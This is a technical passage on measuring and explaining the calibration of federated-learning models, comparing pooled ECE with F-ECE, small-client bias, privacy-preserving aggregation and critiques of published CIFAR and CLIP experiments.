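Under pure label skew, the likelihood ratio of 4 is the same at every client. The federation can supply it, and each client can multiply it by its own odds of melanoma to work out its own final probability. A client then has to estimate only its prevalence, which takes far fewer labelled cases than checking every level of confidence. With 200 confirmed diagnoses, the village practice would know its prevalence of 0.10 to within about 0.04. This works only if melanomas look the same in every client's images. If the hospitals use different cameras, the likelihood ratio can differ between them, and each hospital again needs enough labelled cases to check the model's confidence directly.

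## Measuring calibration when the test data stay with the clients

Researchers have to estimate a model's calibration error from a finite set of test cases. The standard estimate treats those cases as a single set. A federation can compute it without moving the cases off the clients, but errors at different clients can cancel out. Measuring the error separately at each client avoids this cancellation, but when clients have few test cases, it gives high error figures even for well-calibrated models.

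### The usual measures

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test cases into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / n) · |conf_s − acc_s|

Here n_s is the number of cases in bin s, n is the total number of cases, conf_s is the bin's average confidence and acc_s is its accuracy. The most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020). Suppose 60 of 100 cases fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 fall in a second bin, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

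Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can therefore lower the measured calibration error but not raise it, and that a model with a binned error of zero can have a true error of 0.49. When they tested a recalibrated network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

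Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, however few cases the bin holds, so a bin with only two cases can determine it. Papers also use the name for different quantities. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, list a maximum calibration error of 1.64% next to an ECE of 4.94%. The largest gap can't be smaller than the ECE, which is a weighted average of the gaps, so they probably multiplied each gap by its bin's share of the cases before taking the maximum.

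Classwise ECE makes the same comparison for every class:

cwECE = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_s (n_{i,s} / n) · |p̄_{i,s} − f_{i,s}|

For each class i of the m classes, bin s holds the n_{i,s} cases whose predicted probability for that class falls in the bin's range. The average of those probabilities is p̄_{i,s}, and f_{i,s} is the share of the cases that belong to the class. Classwise ECE can be zero even when the probabilities for all classes, taken together, are not calibrated.

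The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score do not use bins. The negative log-likelihood averages −ln p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the true class. Both scores also improve when a model separates the cases well, so a miscalibrated model can score better than a calibrated one. For example, the informative melanoma model described earlier had a Brier score of 0.068. If it overstated every risk by 0.05, its score would be 0.070, still better than the 0.090 of the calibrated model that ignores the photograph. The negative log-likelihood is very sensitive to confident mistakes. A true class with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, ten times as much as one with a probability of 0.5, so a single case can dominate the result at a small client.

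### Pooled ECE and F-ECE

For client k and bin s, let C_{k,s} be the sum of the confidences and A_{k,s} the number of correct predictions. Their difference, D_{k,s} = C_{k,s} − A_{k,s}, is positive if the model is overconfident in that bin. With n for the total number of test cases, the ECE of the pooled cases is

pooled ECE = (1/n) Σ_s | Σ_k D_{k,s} |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Your Head*, define the federated expected calibration error, F-ECE, which takes the gaps within each client's own bins and weights them by number of cases:

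F-ECE = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_s | D_{k,s} |

The two formulas differ only in whether the absolute value comes after or before the sum over clients. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so for every bin

| Σ_k D_{k,s} | ≤ Σ_k | D_{k,s} |

Summing over the bins and dividing by n gives pooled ECE ≤ F-ECE. The two are equal only if no bin contains overconfidence at one client and underconfidence at another.

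Suppose the two hospitals with a stated confidence of 0.80 each have 1,000 test cases. The expected number of correct predictions minus the actual number is 800 − 950 = −150 at hospital A and 800 − 650 = 150 at hospital B. Pooled ECE is |−150 + 150| / 2,000 = 0, and F-ECE is (150 + 150) / 2,000 = 0.15.

The inequality requires every client to use the same bin edges. Chen and colleagues let each client choose its own, so F-ECE can be the lower of the two. For example, if a client puts all its cases in one bin, overconfidence at high confidence can cancel underconfidence at low confidence, although the server's finer bins would show both.

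F-ECE also works for personalised models, because each client can compute confidences with its own model. This makes it possible to compare global and personalised models on the same test cases.

### What the clients have to send

To compute pooled ECE, each client sends the server the number of predictions in each bin, their summed confidence and the number that are correct, which comes to 45 numbers for 15 bins. The server needs only the totals across clients, so secure aggregation gives exactly the same result as pooling the test cases.

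Those totals are not enough for F-ECE, because each client has to take the absolute values of its D_{k,s} before they are added. But each client can send the single number Σ_s |D_{k,s}|. Hospitals A and B would each send 150, and the server would divide the sum by the total number of cases, which it gets from the counts.

| Measure | What each client sends |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled ECE, 15 bins | 45 numbers |
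| F-ECE | 1 number |
| Log-likelihood or Brier score | 1 number each |
| Pooled classwise ECE, 10 classes and 15 bins | 450 numbers |

Log-likelihood and Brier scores are averages over test cases. Each client adds up the scores of its own cases, and the server adds these sums together and divides by n, the total number of cases. The result is the same as if all the cases were in one place.

These scores can also reveal the errors that cancel in pooled ECE. Suppose hospital A replaces the confidence of 0.80 with 0.95 and hospital B replaces it with 0.65, so that confidence matches accuracy at each hospital. Pooled ECE is zero before and after the change. The Brier score for whether a prediction is correct falls from 0.160 to 0.1375, a difference of 0.0225, which is the square of the 0.15 gap at each hospital before the change.

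Aggregate statistics can still reveal private information. If a bin holds only one patient, its count and its number of correct answers show whether the model was right about that patient. Cormode and Markov (2022) point out in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* that this can effectively reveal the label. Secure aggregation helps less in a small federation, because anyone who knows every other client's numbers can subtract them from the total.

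### What noise and clipping do to the histograms

Cormode and Markov developed a private method for models that decide between two classes. Each client reports how many of its positive and negative examples fall into each range of scores, and the server adds these histograms together. They compare three levels of protection:

- Secure aggregation alone gives the server the exact totals.
- With distributed differential privacy, each client also adds a little noise, and only the noisy total becomes visible.
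- With local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own message, so it doesn't have to rely on secure aggregation.

They prefer buckets with equal numbers of examples. Clients count how many of their scores fall in successively finer divisions of the range from 0 to 1, and the server adds up the counts to find the bucket edges. Halving the range ten times locates an edge to within about 0.001.

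The server can then use the histogram to map each score to an observed frequency. With B buckets and M clients holding one example each, the mapping has an error of order 1/B because scores within a bucket differ, and a sampling error of order √(B/M). Adding buckets reduces the first error but increases the second. The total error is smallest with about M^(1/3) buckets, where it is of order M^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many clients. With local privacy, the error shrinks only as M^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

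Distributed privacy hardly changes the result because the noise it adds is smaller than the random variation already in the data. Suppose 100,000 clients with one example each fill 20 buckets evenly. A bucket of 5,000 examples with a true frequency of 0.80 has about 4,000 positives, give or take 28 by chance. If ε, which sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, equals 1, distributed privacy adds an error of order 1 to that count, while local privacy adds an error of order √100,000, or about 300.

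Cormode and Markov tested the method on three synthetic datasets of 600,000 to a million rows. After correction with the histograms, calibration error was about 0.01 under secure aggregation and under distributed privacy with ε = 1. It was 0.02 or more under local privacy, even with the weaker privacy setting ε = 5. Two of the classifiers started with errors of about 0.1 and 0.08, so the method reduced their error under all three forms of protection. The third was already well calibrated, and correcting it under local privacy made its calibration worse.

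These results assume privacy guarantees that hide one example. Hiding everything a client holds is harder, because the system must first clip each client's histogram, scaling it down if it exceeds a maximum size. Maddock and colleagues clip positives and negatives separately, since any single class has far more negatives than positives. Separate clipping can distort the observed frequencies. For example, if it cuts a client's positives to a quarter and leaves its negatives unchanged, a bin with 20 of each becomes one with 5 positives and 20 negatives, and the observed frequency drops from 0.50 to 0.20. Adding more similar clients does not remove this distortion.

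A correction fitted with clipping and noise can make calibration much worse. On handwritten digits, Maddock and colleagues found a classwise ECE of 0.77% before any correction. A histogram-based correction lowered it to 0.56%, but the same kind of correction with clipping and noise at ε = 1 raised it to 9.4%.

Cormode and Markov count it as an advantage that their histograms do not depend on how the data are distributed among clients. This is an advantage for pooled measures, but it also means that the summed histograms cannot show whether the model is calibrated at any one client. F-ECE needs a separate number from each client. Noise of about 1 is enough to protect a single example, because adding or removing one case changes a client's Σ_s |D_{k,s}| by at most 1, and noise of that size hardly matters in a total over 10,000 cases. Hiding a whole hospital with 6,000 cases would take noise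 thousands of times larger.

### Small clients look miscalibrated

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a client has five test cases in the bin at 0.80. The number of correct predictions varies by chance, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is zero only when exactly four are correct.

| Correct out of 5 | Probability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.00 |
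| 3 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.80 |

Weighting each gap by its probability gives an average of 0.13. For larger bins with true frequency c, the average gap is approximately

0.8 × √( c(1 − c) / n_s )

With 500 cases this is about 0.014. If a perfectly calibrated model's 500 predictions are spread over 100 clients with five cases each, pooled ECE is therefore about 0.014, but F-ECE is about 0.13. Adding clients of the same size does not lower F-ECE, because the absolute value makes every chance deviation count as error.

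Experiments often use clients with small test sets. When Maddock and colleagues divided their image datasets evenly among 100 clients, each had 70 test images. In FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the average client had 23. Maddock and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting classwise ECE over all the clients' test sets together.

Singha and colleagues compute ECE at each client and then average it. They adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text, using a method called CoOp, and report an ECE on CIFAR-10 of 1.00% with centralised training and 4.94% with federated training on 100 clients. If the clients divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images among themselves, each would have about 100. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 73 of every 100 images a confidence of 0.99 and spreads the other 27 evenly over nine levels from 0.50 to 0.90, each in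 its own bin. Its expected ECE is 6.4% at a client with 100 images and 0.6% on the pooled set, so chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one reported. Federated training may well have harmed calibration, but showing this requires testing both models with the test images divided in the same way.

Even that would not be perfectly fair, because the chance component depends on the confidences. It is smaller for a model that gives nearly every case a confidence of 0.99 than for one that gives many cases 0.70.

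### Better estimates

Merging cases into bins biases ECE downward by hiding error, while estimating accuracy from few cases biases it upward. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats the two biases separately and proves that ECE overestimates the binned error on average. Which bias is larger depends on the data. Roelofs and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated predictions with confidences like those of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and found that ECE from 200 cases was consistently large. For a miscalibrated model, they found that ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins.

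One remedy is to put equal numbers of cases in each bin, so that no bin holds only two or three. Roelofs and colleagues found that this lowered the bias of every binned estimate they tried. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. With this method, they chose the best of three recalibration methods for 7 of 10 networks, compared with 3 of 10 using the standard ECE. In a federation, the server can use Cormode and Markov's procedure to find bin edges that divide the pooled cases equally, but a small client may still have few cases in each bin.

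Debiased estimates subtract the error expected from chance. Kumar and colleagues use one from meteorology that replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(conf_s − acc_s)² − acc_s(1 − acc_s) / (n_s − 1)

The second term estimates how much chance adds to the first. In the bin with five cases, the estimate is 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 if all five are correct and 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 if four are correct. For a calibrated model, the average over all six possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly zero, as it should be.

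This correction suits federations because the server can add the corrected values across clients, and chance errors then cancel. For 100 clients with five cases each, the average would typically be within about 0.005 of the true value, so a real gap of 0.15, whose square is 0.0225, would be easy to detect. Clients must send negative values unchanged, since setting them to zero would reintroduce the bias, and the server should take the square root only at the end. The correction can't be computed for bins with a single case.

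Correcting the absolute gap is less exact. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a method that simulates new accuracies around the observed one, measures how much this inflates the gap, and subtracts that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster calculation. For the five-case bin, the correction reduces the average gap from 0.13 to about 0.06. When all five predictions are correct, the simulated accuracies don't vary, so the method subtracts nothing from the gap of 0.20.

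Instead of using bins, kernel estimates calculate the accuracy at a given confidence from all the cases with nearby confidence values, giving closer ones more weight. Clients can compute the weighted sums at a fixed grid of confidence values, and the server can add them as it adds counts. Choosing the range of nearby values involves the same trade-off as choosing bin width, because too wide a range hides error but narrowing it leaves fewer cases for each estimate.

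An estimate also needs a confidence interval. Kumar and colleagues resampled their test set 1,000 times with replacement and based the interval on the spread of the results. A federation should resample whole clients as well as cases if the conclusion is meant to hold for similar clients. Resampling doesn't remove bias, so an interval around an ordinary F-ECE can be narrow and still exclude the true value. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds its interval on a debiased estimate. Some bias remains for miscalibrated models because the true error varies within a bin, but this bias shrinks as the bins get narrower.

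A small calibration error does not prove that a model is well calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) compared debiased calibration errors with the results of formal calibration tests on networks for three image datasets and found no clear relation between them. Ordinary ECE can mislead in the opposite direction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that tests using it reject well-calibrated models too often.

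Any federation can also run a simple check. Each client replaces the actual results with random ones, so that a prediction with confidence 0.80 is marked correct with probability 0.80, and recomputes its contribution to F-ECE. After many repetitions, the server can estimate the F-ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have with the same confidences and clients.

### Averages over cases, averages over clients, and the worst client

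Suppose a federation consists of one hospital and nine village practices.

| Clients | Test cases at each | True calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hospital | 9,100 | 0.02 |
| 8 practices | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1 practice | 100 | 0.30 |

The case-weighted average, as in F-ECE, is 0.032 and applies to a patient picked at random from the federation. The client-weighted average, which Singha and colleagues use, is 0.136 and applies to a client picked at random. The worst client has a gap of 0.30, which is the figure an organisation needs if it wants to know whether any member should stop relying on the model.

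Summaries that give more weight to small clients are more affected by chance. A client-weighted average gives a practice with 100 cases as much influence as a hospital with 9,100. The worst-client figure is even more sensitive to chance. If 100 clients each have five cases at confidence 0.80 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the largest gap is almost certain to be at least 0.40, and it is at least 0.60 in about half of all trials. A worst-client figure therefore needs a minimum number of cases per client and an interval for the worst client. A high percentile, such as the gap that 90% of clients stay below, depends less on a chance result at one client.

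The spread of calibration error across clients is worth measuring. Peng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with five clients and found that the error could differ greatly from one client to another when the clients' data were skewed. Secure aggregation can't directly give a maximum or a percentile, because it only adds the values clients send. But each client can send a 1 for the range that contains its error and a 0 for every other range, and the totals form a histogram of clients.

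### Why the predicted class is not enough

Maddock and colleagues prefer classwise ECE because it can show differences between methods that ordinary ECE misses. On CIFAR-10 with strong label skew, they recalibrated a model using histogram-based methods and methods that rescale the logits. After enough rounds, the two groups of methods had similar ECE for the predicted class but still differed clearly in classwise ECE. Under differential privacy, the two measures led to the same conclusion.

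The model that marks 80% of melanomas and 20% of moles is confidence-calibrated at both the cancer centre and the village practice, so its F-ECE is zero, but its classwise ECE at the practice is 0.26. The predicted melanoma risks of the 260 marked patients there add up to 208 cases, but only 80 have a melanoma. The predicted risks of the 740 unmarked patients add up to 148 cases, but only 20 have one. Each group contributes an error of 128 cases, and dividing the total of 256 by the 1,000 patients gives 0.26.

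Pooling can hide errors in classwise ECE too. The triangle inequality applies to each class separately, so the pooled figure can be zero even if one client overstates the risk of melanoma and another understates it. Measuring classwise gaps within each client is safest but needs the most data. FEMNIST has 62 classes and an average of 23 test cases per client, so most classes have no example at a typical client. A federation like this can compute classwise ECE on the pool, and within clients only for a few important classes.

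Classwise ECE is not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. Most classes get a probability close to zero on most inputs, and averaging over more of them makes the result smaller. In Maddock and colleagues' experiments with strict privacy, one correction method failed badly on five datasets. Its classwise ECE was about 10% on the three datasets with 10 classes, 1.0% on the one with 100 and 0.5% on the one with 200.

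### What a calibration report should contain

An adequate report for a federated model would give:

1. The definition of every measure, including the number of bins, how the researchers chose the edges, and whether all clients used the same ones.
2. Pooled ECE and F-ECE on the same bins, together with the F-ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same clients. For the two hospitals with 1,000 cases each, these figures would be 0, 0.15 and 0.01.
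3. A debiased estimate of the error within clients, with a confidence interval.
4. The distribution of errors over clients, with each client's number of test cases where privacy allows. Clients with too few cases should appear as "unknown", not as well or badly calibrated.
5. Classwise errors for the classes on which decisions depend, within each client that has enough examples.
6. Accuracy and a log-likelihood or Brier score, since a model that always gives the base rate can do well on all the other measures.
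7. The privacy protection used for the evaluation, including the noise level, any clipping, and whether the guarantee covers one case or a whole client.
8. Which clients supplied test data and when, because the figures may not hold for a hospital that did not take part or whose mix of patients has changed since.

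## How federated training disturbs calibration

In most experiments, a federated model is worse calibrated than a model trained on the same data in one place. The usual explanation is that clients with different class frequencies pull the model in different directions, so the average of their models differs from the model that pooled data would have produced. Some experiments support this, but several of their results could have other explanations.

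### How skewed labels lead to a miscalibrated average

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Each client trains the server's model on its own data, which teaches the model that client's class frequencies. At a client with no melanomas, every example pushes the melanoma score down and nothing pushes it up.
2. The client takes many training steps before it reports back, so its weights move towards the best model for its own data. Researchers call this client drift.
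3. The server averages the weights. The result is generally not the best model for the pooled data.
4. If only some clients take part in a round, the average also leans towards the classes that are common among them.

The effect should be strongest in the last layer. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights for class i is (p_i − t_i) · z, where z is the list of features the network has computed, p_i is the predicted probability and t_i is 1 if the example belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. If images of the same class have similar features at every client, as Peng and colleagues assume, the clients' updates differ only in the last layer, because the class frequencies enter there. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that the last layer differs most between clients.

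Averaging can spoil calibration, as a very simple example shows. Suppose a model ignores the photograph and has a single weight b, from which it computes the probability of melanoma as 1 / (1 + exp(−b)). The cancer centre, where half of the lesions are melanomas, trains b to 0. The village practice, where one in ten lesions is a melanoma, trains b to ln(1/9) = −2.20. If the two clients are equally large, the server's average is −1.10, which gives a probability of 0.25. But the frequency of melanoma in the pooled data is 0.30, so the averaged model is miscalibrated although each client's own model was calibrated on its own data. Further rounds don't help, because each client trains b back to the same value.

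The problem disappears if each client takes only one small step per round. The gradient at a client is then the stated probability minus that client's prevalence, and the average of the two gradients is the stated probability minus 0.30, exactly as in central training. Singha and colleagues prove a general version. After K local steps, the gap between the federated and the central weights is

θ_fed − θ_central = −η Σ_k Σ_n q_n · [ g_n(θ_{n,k}) − g_n(θ_{c,k}) ]

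with k running from 0 to K − 1. Here η is the size of a step, q_n is client n's share of the data and g_n is the gradient of its loss. The weights after k steps are θ_{n,k} at client n and θ_{c,k} in central training. All of them start from the same point, so the gap is zero when K = 1. From the second step on, the clients compute their gradients at different points and a gap can open.

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

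Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with a Dirichlet split, and each client made ten passes over its data per round. They trained models with FedAvg and with four methods designed to cope with heterogeneity (FedProx, MOON, FedDyn and FedNTD). All five methods produced models with a higher F-ECE than a centrally trained model. The federated models were also less accurate, but Chen and colleagues plotted F-ECE against accuracy and concluded that the loss of accuracy did not explain the higher F-ECE.

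They then varied the conditions for FedAvg, over 2,000 rounds.

| Condition | Settings | Reported effect on F-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data per client, no skew | equal or unequal | little |
| Local passes per round | 10, 20 or 50 | little |
| Label skew | α of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, or no skew | higher with more skew |
| Share of clients per round, skewed data | 20% to 100% | higher with fewer clients |
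| Share of clients per round, no skew | 20% to 100% | little |

The participation results fit the mechanism. Without skew, any sample of clients has the same mix of classes, so it matters little which clients take part.

The result on local passes is harder to explain by drift, since longer local training should move the clients further apart. One possible reason is that ten passes already bring each client close to its own best model. In the example with a single weight, longer training makes no difference once b has reached 0 at one client and −2.20 at the other. A sharper test would compare ten passes with one pass or a few steps. A later table by Chen and colleagues, from a run with 10 clients, does show F-ECE rising from 0.162 with 10 local passes to 0.175 with 20 and 0.205 with 40.

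### Does more skew always make calibration worse?

The same table contradicts the finding that more skew means a higher F-ECE. For plain FedAvg it gives these figures:

| Dirichlet α | Accuracy | F-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (most skew) | 57.8% | 0.123 |
| 0.1 | 59.8% | 0.162 |
| 0.5 (least skew) | 66.7% | 0.241 |

F-ECE doubles as skew falls. The set-ups differ, since the table comes from 10 clients that all took part in each of 100 rounds. Participation may be part of the explanation, because with α at 0.1, F-ECE in the table rises from 0.162 to 0.280 when only a fifth of the clients take part. Skew may therefore harm calibration most when few clients contribute to a round. That doesn't explain why the least skewed data gave the worst result when all clients took part.

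Models trained on similar data may reinforce one another's confidence. If the three models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence would be accuracy plus F-ECE, which is 0.70, 0.76 and 0.91. Confidence would then rise much faster than accuracy as skew falls. Averaging could produce this pattern. Suppose that averaging two clients' weights roughly averages their logits. If both clients' models put the logit for "melanoma" 4 above the logit for "mole", the gap stays at 4 and the confidence is 0.98. If one model puts it 4 above and the other 2 below, the average gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73.

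Another possibility is that the rows are not comparable, because changing α probably changed the clients' test sets as well as their training sets. Accuracy rose to around 90% when Chen and colleagues adapted models to each client, which would be surprising on a test set with an even mix of classes. The table also gives no spread over repeated runs, and some of its variation has no obvious pattern. For example, F-ECE is 0.162 with 10 clients, 0.183 with 50 and 0.123 with 100.

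Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of changing test sets by measuring ECE on a sample of the pooled data. They trained FedAvg models with 20 clients, five of which took part in each round. The table shows global ECE in percent.

| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 (most skew) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
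| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 25.7 | 31.8 |

The most skewed split has the highest error on every dataset, although on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the error first falls slightly as the skew increases. Peng and colleagues give a margin of error for each figure, but these margins are hard to interpret. Each is about 24% of its figure, which would be very unlikely if the margins were measured spreads over repeated runs.

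Together, these results make it likely that strong skew harms calibration when only a minority of clients take part in each round, but they don't establish that calibration steadily worsens as skew increases.

### Is the last layer to blame?

To find the source of the miscalibration, Chen and colleagues froze the layers that compute features and had each client retrain only the classification head, the layers that turn features into logits, on its own data. Retraining the whole head for one pass over the data brought F-ECE below that of the centrally trained model, and five passes lowered it further. Retraining only the final layer helped less. Retraining the head barely changed the model's entropy on unfamiliar images.

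Chen and colleagues call the head the primary cause of the problem in one place and one of the main causes in another. The weaker claim fits their other results better. Retraining a single head lowered F-ECE from 0.168 to 0.073 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.458 to 0.426 on CIFAR-100 with a larger network.

Retraining on a client's own data also adapts the model to that client's class frequencies, and this alone can lower F-ECE. Even a global model that is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data gives the wrong melanoma risk for a suspicious photograph at both the cancer centre and the village practice. Retraining the last layer at each client would correct that client's estimates. Chen and colleagues' results support this explanation. The personalised methods FedPAC, FedALA and FedFOMO, which give each client its own model, all had a lower F-ECE than central training.

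A fairer comparison would let the clients retrain the head of the centrally trained model too. If its F-ECE fell as much as the federated model's, the improvement would come from personalisation. One could also retrain the federated head on pooled data and measure pooled ECE, since this involves no personalisation. Luo and colleagues retrained the head this way but measured only accuracy.

If drift were the main cause, methods that limit it should also improve calibration. FedProx, for example, adds a penalty that keeps each client's weights close to the server's. Chu and colleagues compared five training methods, with 50 clients and an α of 0.5. They tested the global model on the whole test set, so small clients could not inflate the error.

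| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-100 | ECE on FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| FedProx | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Scaffold | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| FedDyn | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| FedNova | 11.5% | 4.9% |

All four alternatives were more accurate than FedAvg on both datasets, but only FedProx was better calibrated, and only on CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues found a clearer benefit on handwritten digits with strong skew, where FedProx reduced global ECE from 4.6% to 3.2% and raised accuracy from 81% to 90%. Either these methods limit drift too little to help reliably, or something else, such as ordinary overfitting at the clients, contributes much of the miscalibration.

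### Does the error have a permanent floor?

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They prove a lower bound on the global calibration error of a model after R rounds of FedAvg:

global calibration error ≥ Ω( √(G/2) / (μR²) )

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". G is a limit on how far any client's class frequencies are from the pooled ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The number μ describes how strongly curved the objective function is. The theorem assumes that

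- there are two classes and more than two clients,
- the clients differ only in label skew,
- features of the same class vary little, so the clients' gradients differ only in the last layer, and
- the objective function is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima.

The proof starts from the fact that the model with the lowest loss on the pooled data outputs the true probabilities and is therefore calibrated. G then limits how much the clients' gradients can differ. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there is a convex function with gradients that differ by up to this limit for which FedAvg stays at least a certain distance from the best model. The last step turns this distance into a calibration error.

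Peng and colleagues take the result to mean that global calibration error has a lower limit even when differences in the clients' class frequencies are limited. But this lower bound shrinks in proportion to the square of the number of training rounds. It is a hundred times smaller after 100 rounds than after 10 and approaches zero as training continues, so it does not set a permanent minimum error.

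The bound also concerns the worst case. FedAvg does this badly for at least one objective function, but its error may be much smaller for others. The proof shows that classification with label skew belongs to the class of problems that Karimireddy and colleagues consider, but not that the bad function is itself a classification problem. Neural networks also don't have convex objectives.

A more basic problem is that the last step uses the event's frequency for the individual input instead of its frequency among all cases given the same stated probability. The proof therefore gives a lower bound on the distance between the model's outputs and the true probabilities. This distance can be large even for a calibrated model, such as the one that gives every patient at the village practice a melanoma probability of 0.10. Calibration error is never larger than this distance, so a lower bound on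 the distance implies nothing about calibration.

Some error can still remain no matter how many rounds the model trains for. In the single-weight example, the server's model keeps predicting 0.25 instead of 0.30 because each client trains to its own optimum in every round. The clients can reduce this error by taking fewer or smaller steps per round.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The studies disagree about whether federated training makes models overconfident or underconfident. Chen and colleagues describe their federated models as severely overconfident, and Chu and colleagues found overconfidence on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues, however, show a client whose model for handwritten digits is severely underconfident when the data are skewed, but well calibrated when they are not.

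The disagreement may come partly from measuring calibration on different data, since one model can be underconfident at one client and overconfident at another. Peng and colleagues' diagram shows a single client, whereas Chu and colleagues tested on all classes equally.

How overconfident a model can be also depends on the difficulty of the task. A model that is right 95% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on average, but it can understate it by much more. Handwritten digits are easy enough for this limit to matter. Models have far more room for overconfidence on CIFAR-100, where Chu and colleagues' models were right about 61% of the time.

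Clients that train many times over a small dataset tend to become too confident, while averaging models that disagree makes the result less confident. Even simple drift can cause overconfidence and underconfidence at once. Suppose the cancer centre and the village practice each have a perfectly calibrated model that uses the suspicious mark, and the server averages their logits. The averaged model is underconfident about marked photographs, giving them a melanoma probability of 0.57 when the pooled frequency is 0.63, and overconfident about unmarked ones, giving "mole" a probability of 0.92 when the frequency is 0.90.

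Federated models therefore don't necessarily need their confidence lowered. Further evidence comes from Singha and colleagues, who found that raising the temperature above 1 in temperature scaling, which lowers confidence, made several federated models worse calibrated. It should have improved their calibration if they had been overconfident overall.

### Federated CLIP

Those models were versions of CLIP, the pretrained image-text model. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and uses the scaled similarities as logits. Prompt tuning leaves the network unchanged and trains only a few vectors. In the CoOp method, these vectors replace the words "a photo of a". Prompt tuning is popular in federated learning because clients send very little data. Singha and colleagues used 100 clients with skewed labels and trained for 50 rounds,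 with ten clients taking part in each round.

| Method on CIFAR-100 | Central accuracy | Federated accuracy | Central ECE | Federated ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | 77.86% | 72.43% | 1.93% | 9.27% |
| KgCoOp, a related method | 74.73% | 70.68% | 7.83% | 11.20% |
| VPT, which adds vectors on the image side | 80.86% | 77.83% | 1.45% | 7.94% |

Small test sets could explain most of the large increase for CoOp, as they could on CIFAR-10. Singha and colleagues use ten bins and do not state how many test images each client has. If the clients share the 10,000 test images equally, each has 100. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 32 of these a confidence of 0.97 and spreads the other 68 over seven evenly spaced confidence levels from 0.25 to 0.85, with 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 images respectively. Its average confidence is 0.72, which matches CoOp's federated accuracy. Its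 expected ECE, due to chance alone, is about 8% at each client but less than 1% on the full test set.

Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the rise from 1.93% to 9.27%. The figures for KgCoOp also fit this explanation. Its ECE was already high in central training and rose by only 3.4 points, and chance adds less to the measured error when the real error is large. The explanation fails if each client's test set is much larger than 100 images. It also doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, since averaging over small clients doesn't bias accuracy in this way.

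Singha and colleagues then compared prompt tuning with methods that adapt the network itself, which they call backbone fine-tuning. LoRA, for example, adds a small trainable correction to the network's weight matrices, and DoRA is a variant of it. AdaptFormer inserts small extra layers. These are results on CIFAR-100 without any correction for calibration:

| Method | What it trains | Accuracy | ECE |
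| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptFL (federated CoOp) | prompt | 72.43% | 9.27% |
| FedPHA | prompt | 74.23% | 8.91% |
| FedOTP | prompt | 74.81% | 14.44% |
| AdaptFormer | backbone | 82.64% | 6.98% |
| LoRA | backbone | 83.70% | 6.70% |
| DoRA | backbone | 83.18% | 6.88% |

The backbone methods look better calibrated, but they are also more accurate, and chance adds less to the ECE of a model that is rightly more confident. A perfectly calibrated model with 84% accuracy would have an expected ECE of 6% to 7% on 100 images, about the same as the ECE of LoRA and DoRA. FedOTP's ECE is well above what chance would produce, so it is probably badly calibrated.

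The advantage of backbone methods over prompt tuning is smaller in the experiments with fewer clients. When the clients held different kinds of image, such as photos, cartoons and sketches, the lowest ECE was 1.88% for backbone methods and 2.29% for prompt tuning. In tests that included classes left out of training, the figures were 3.70% and 4.11%. Two other backbone methods, LayerNorm and VeRA, did worse than PromptFL in both settings.

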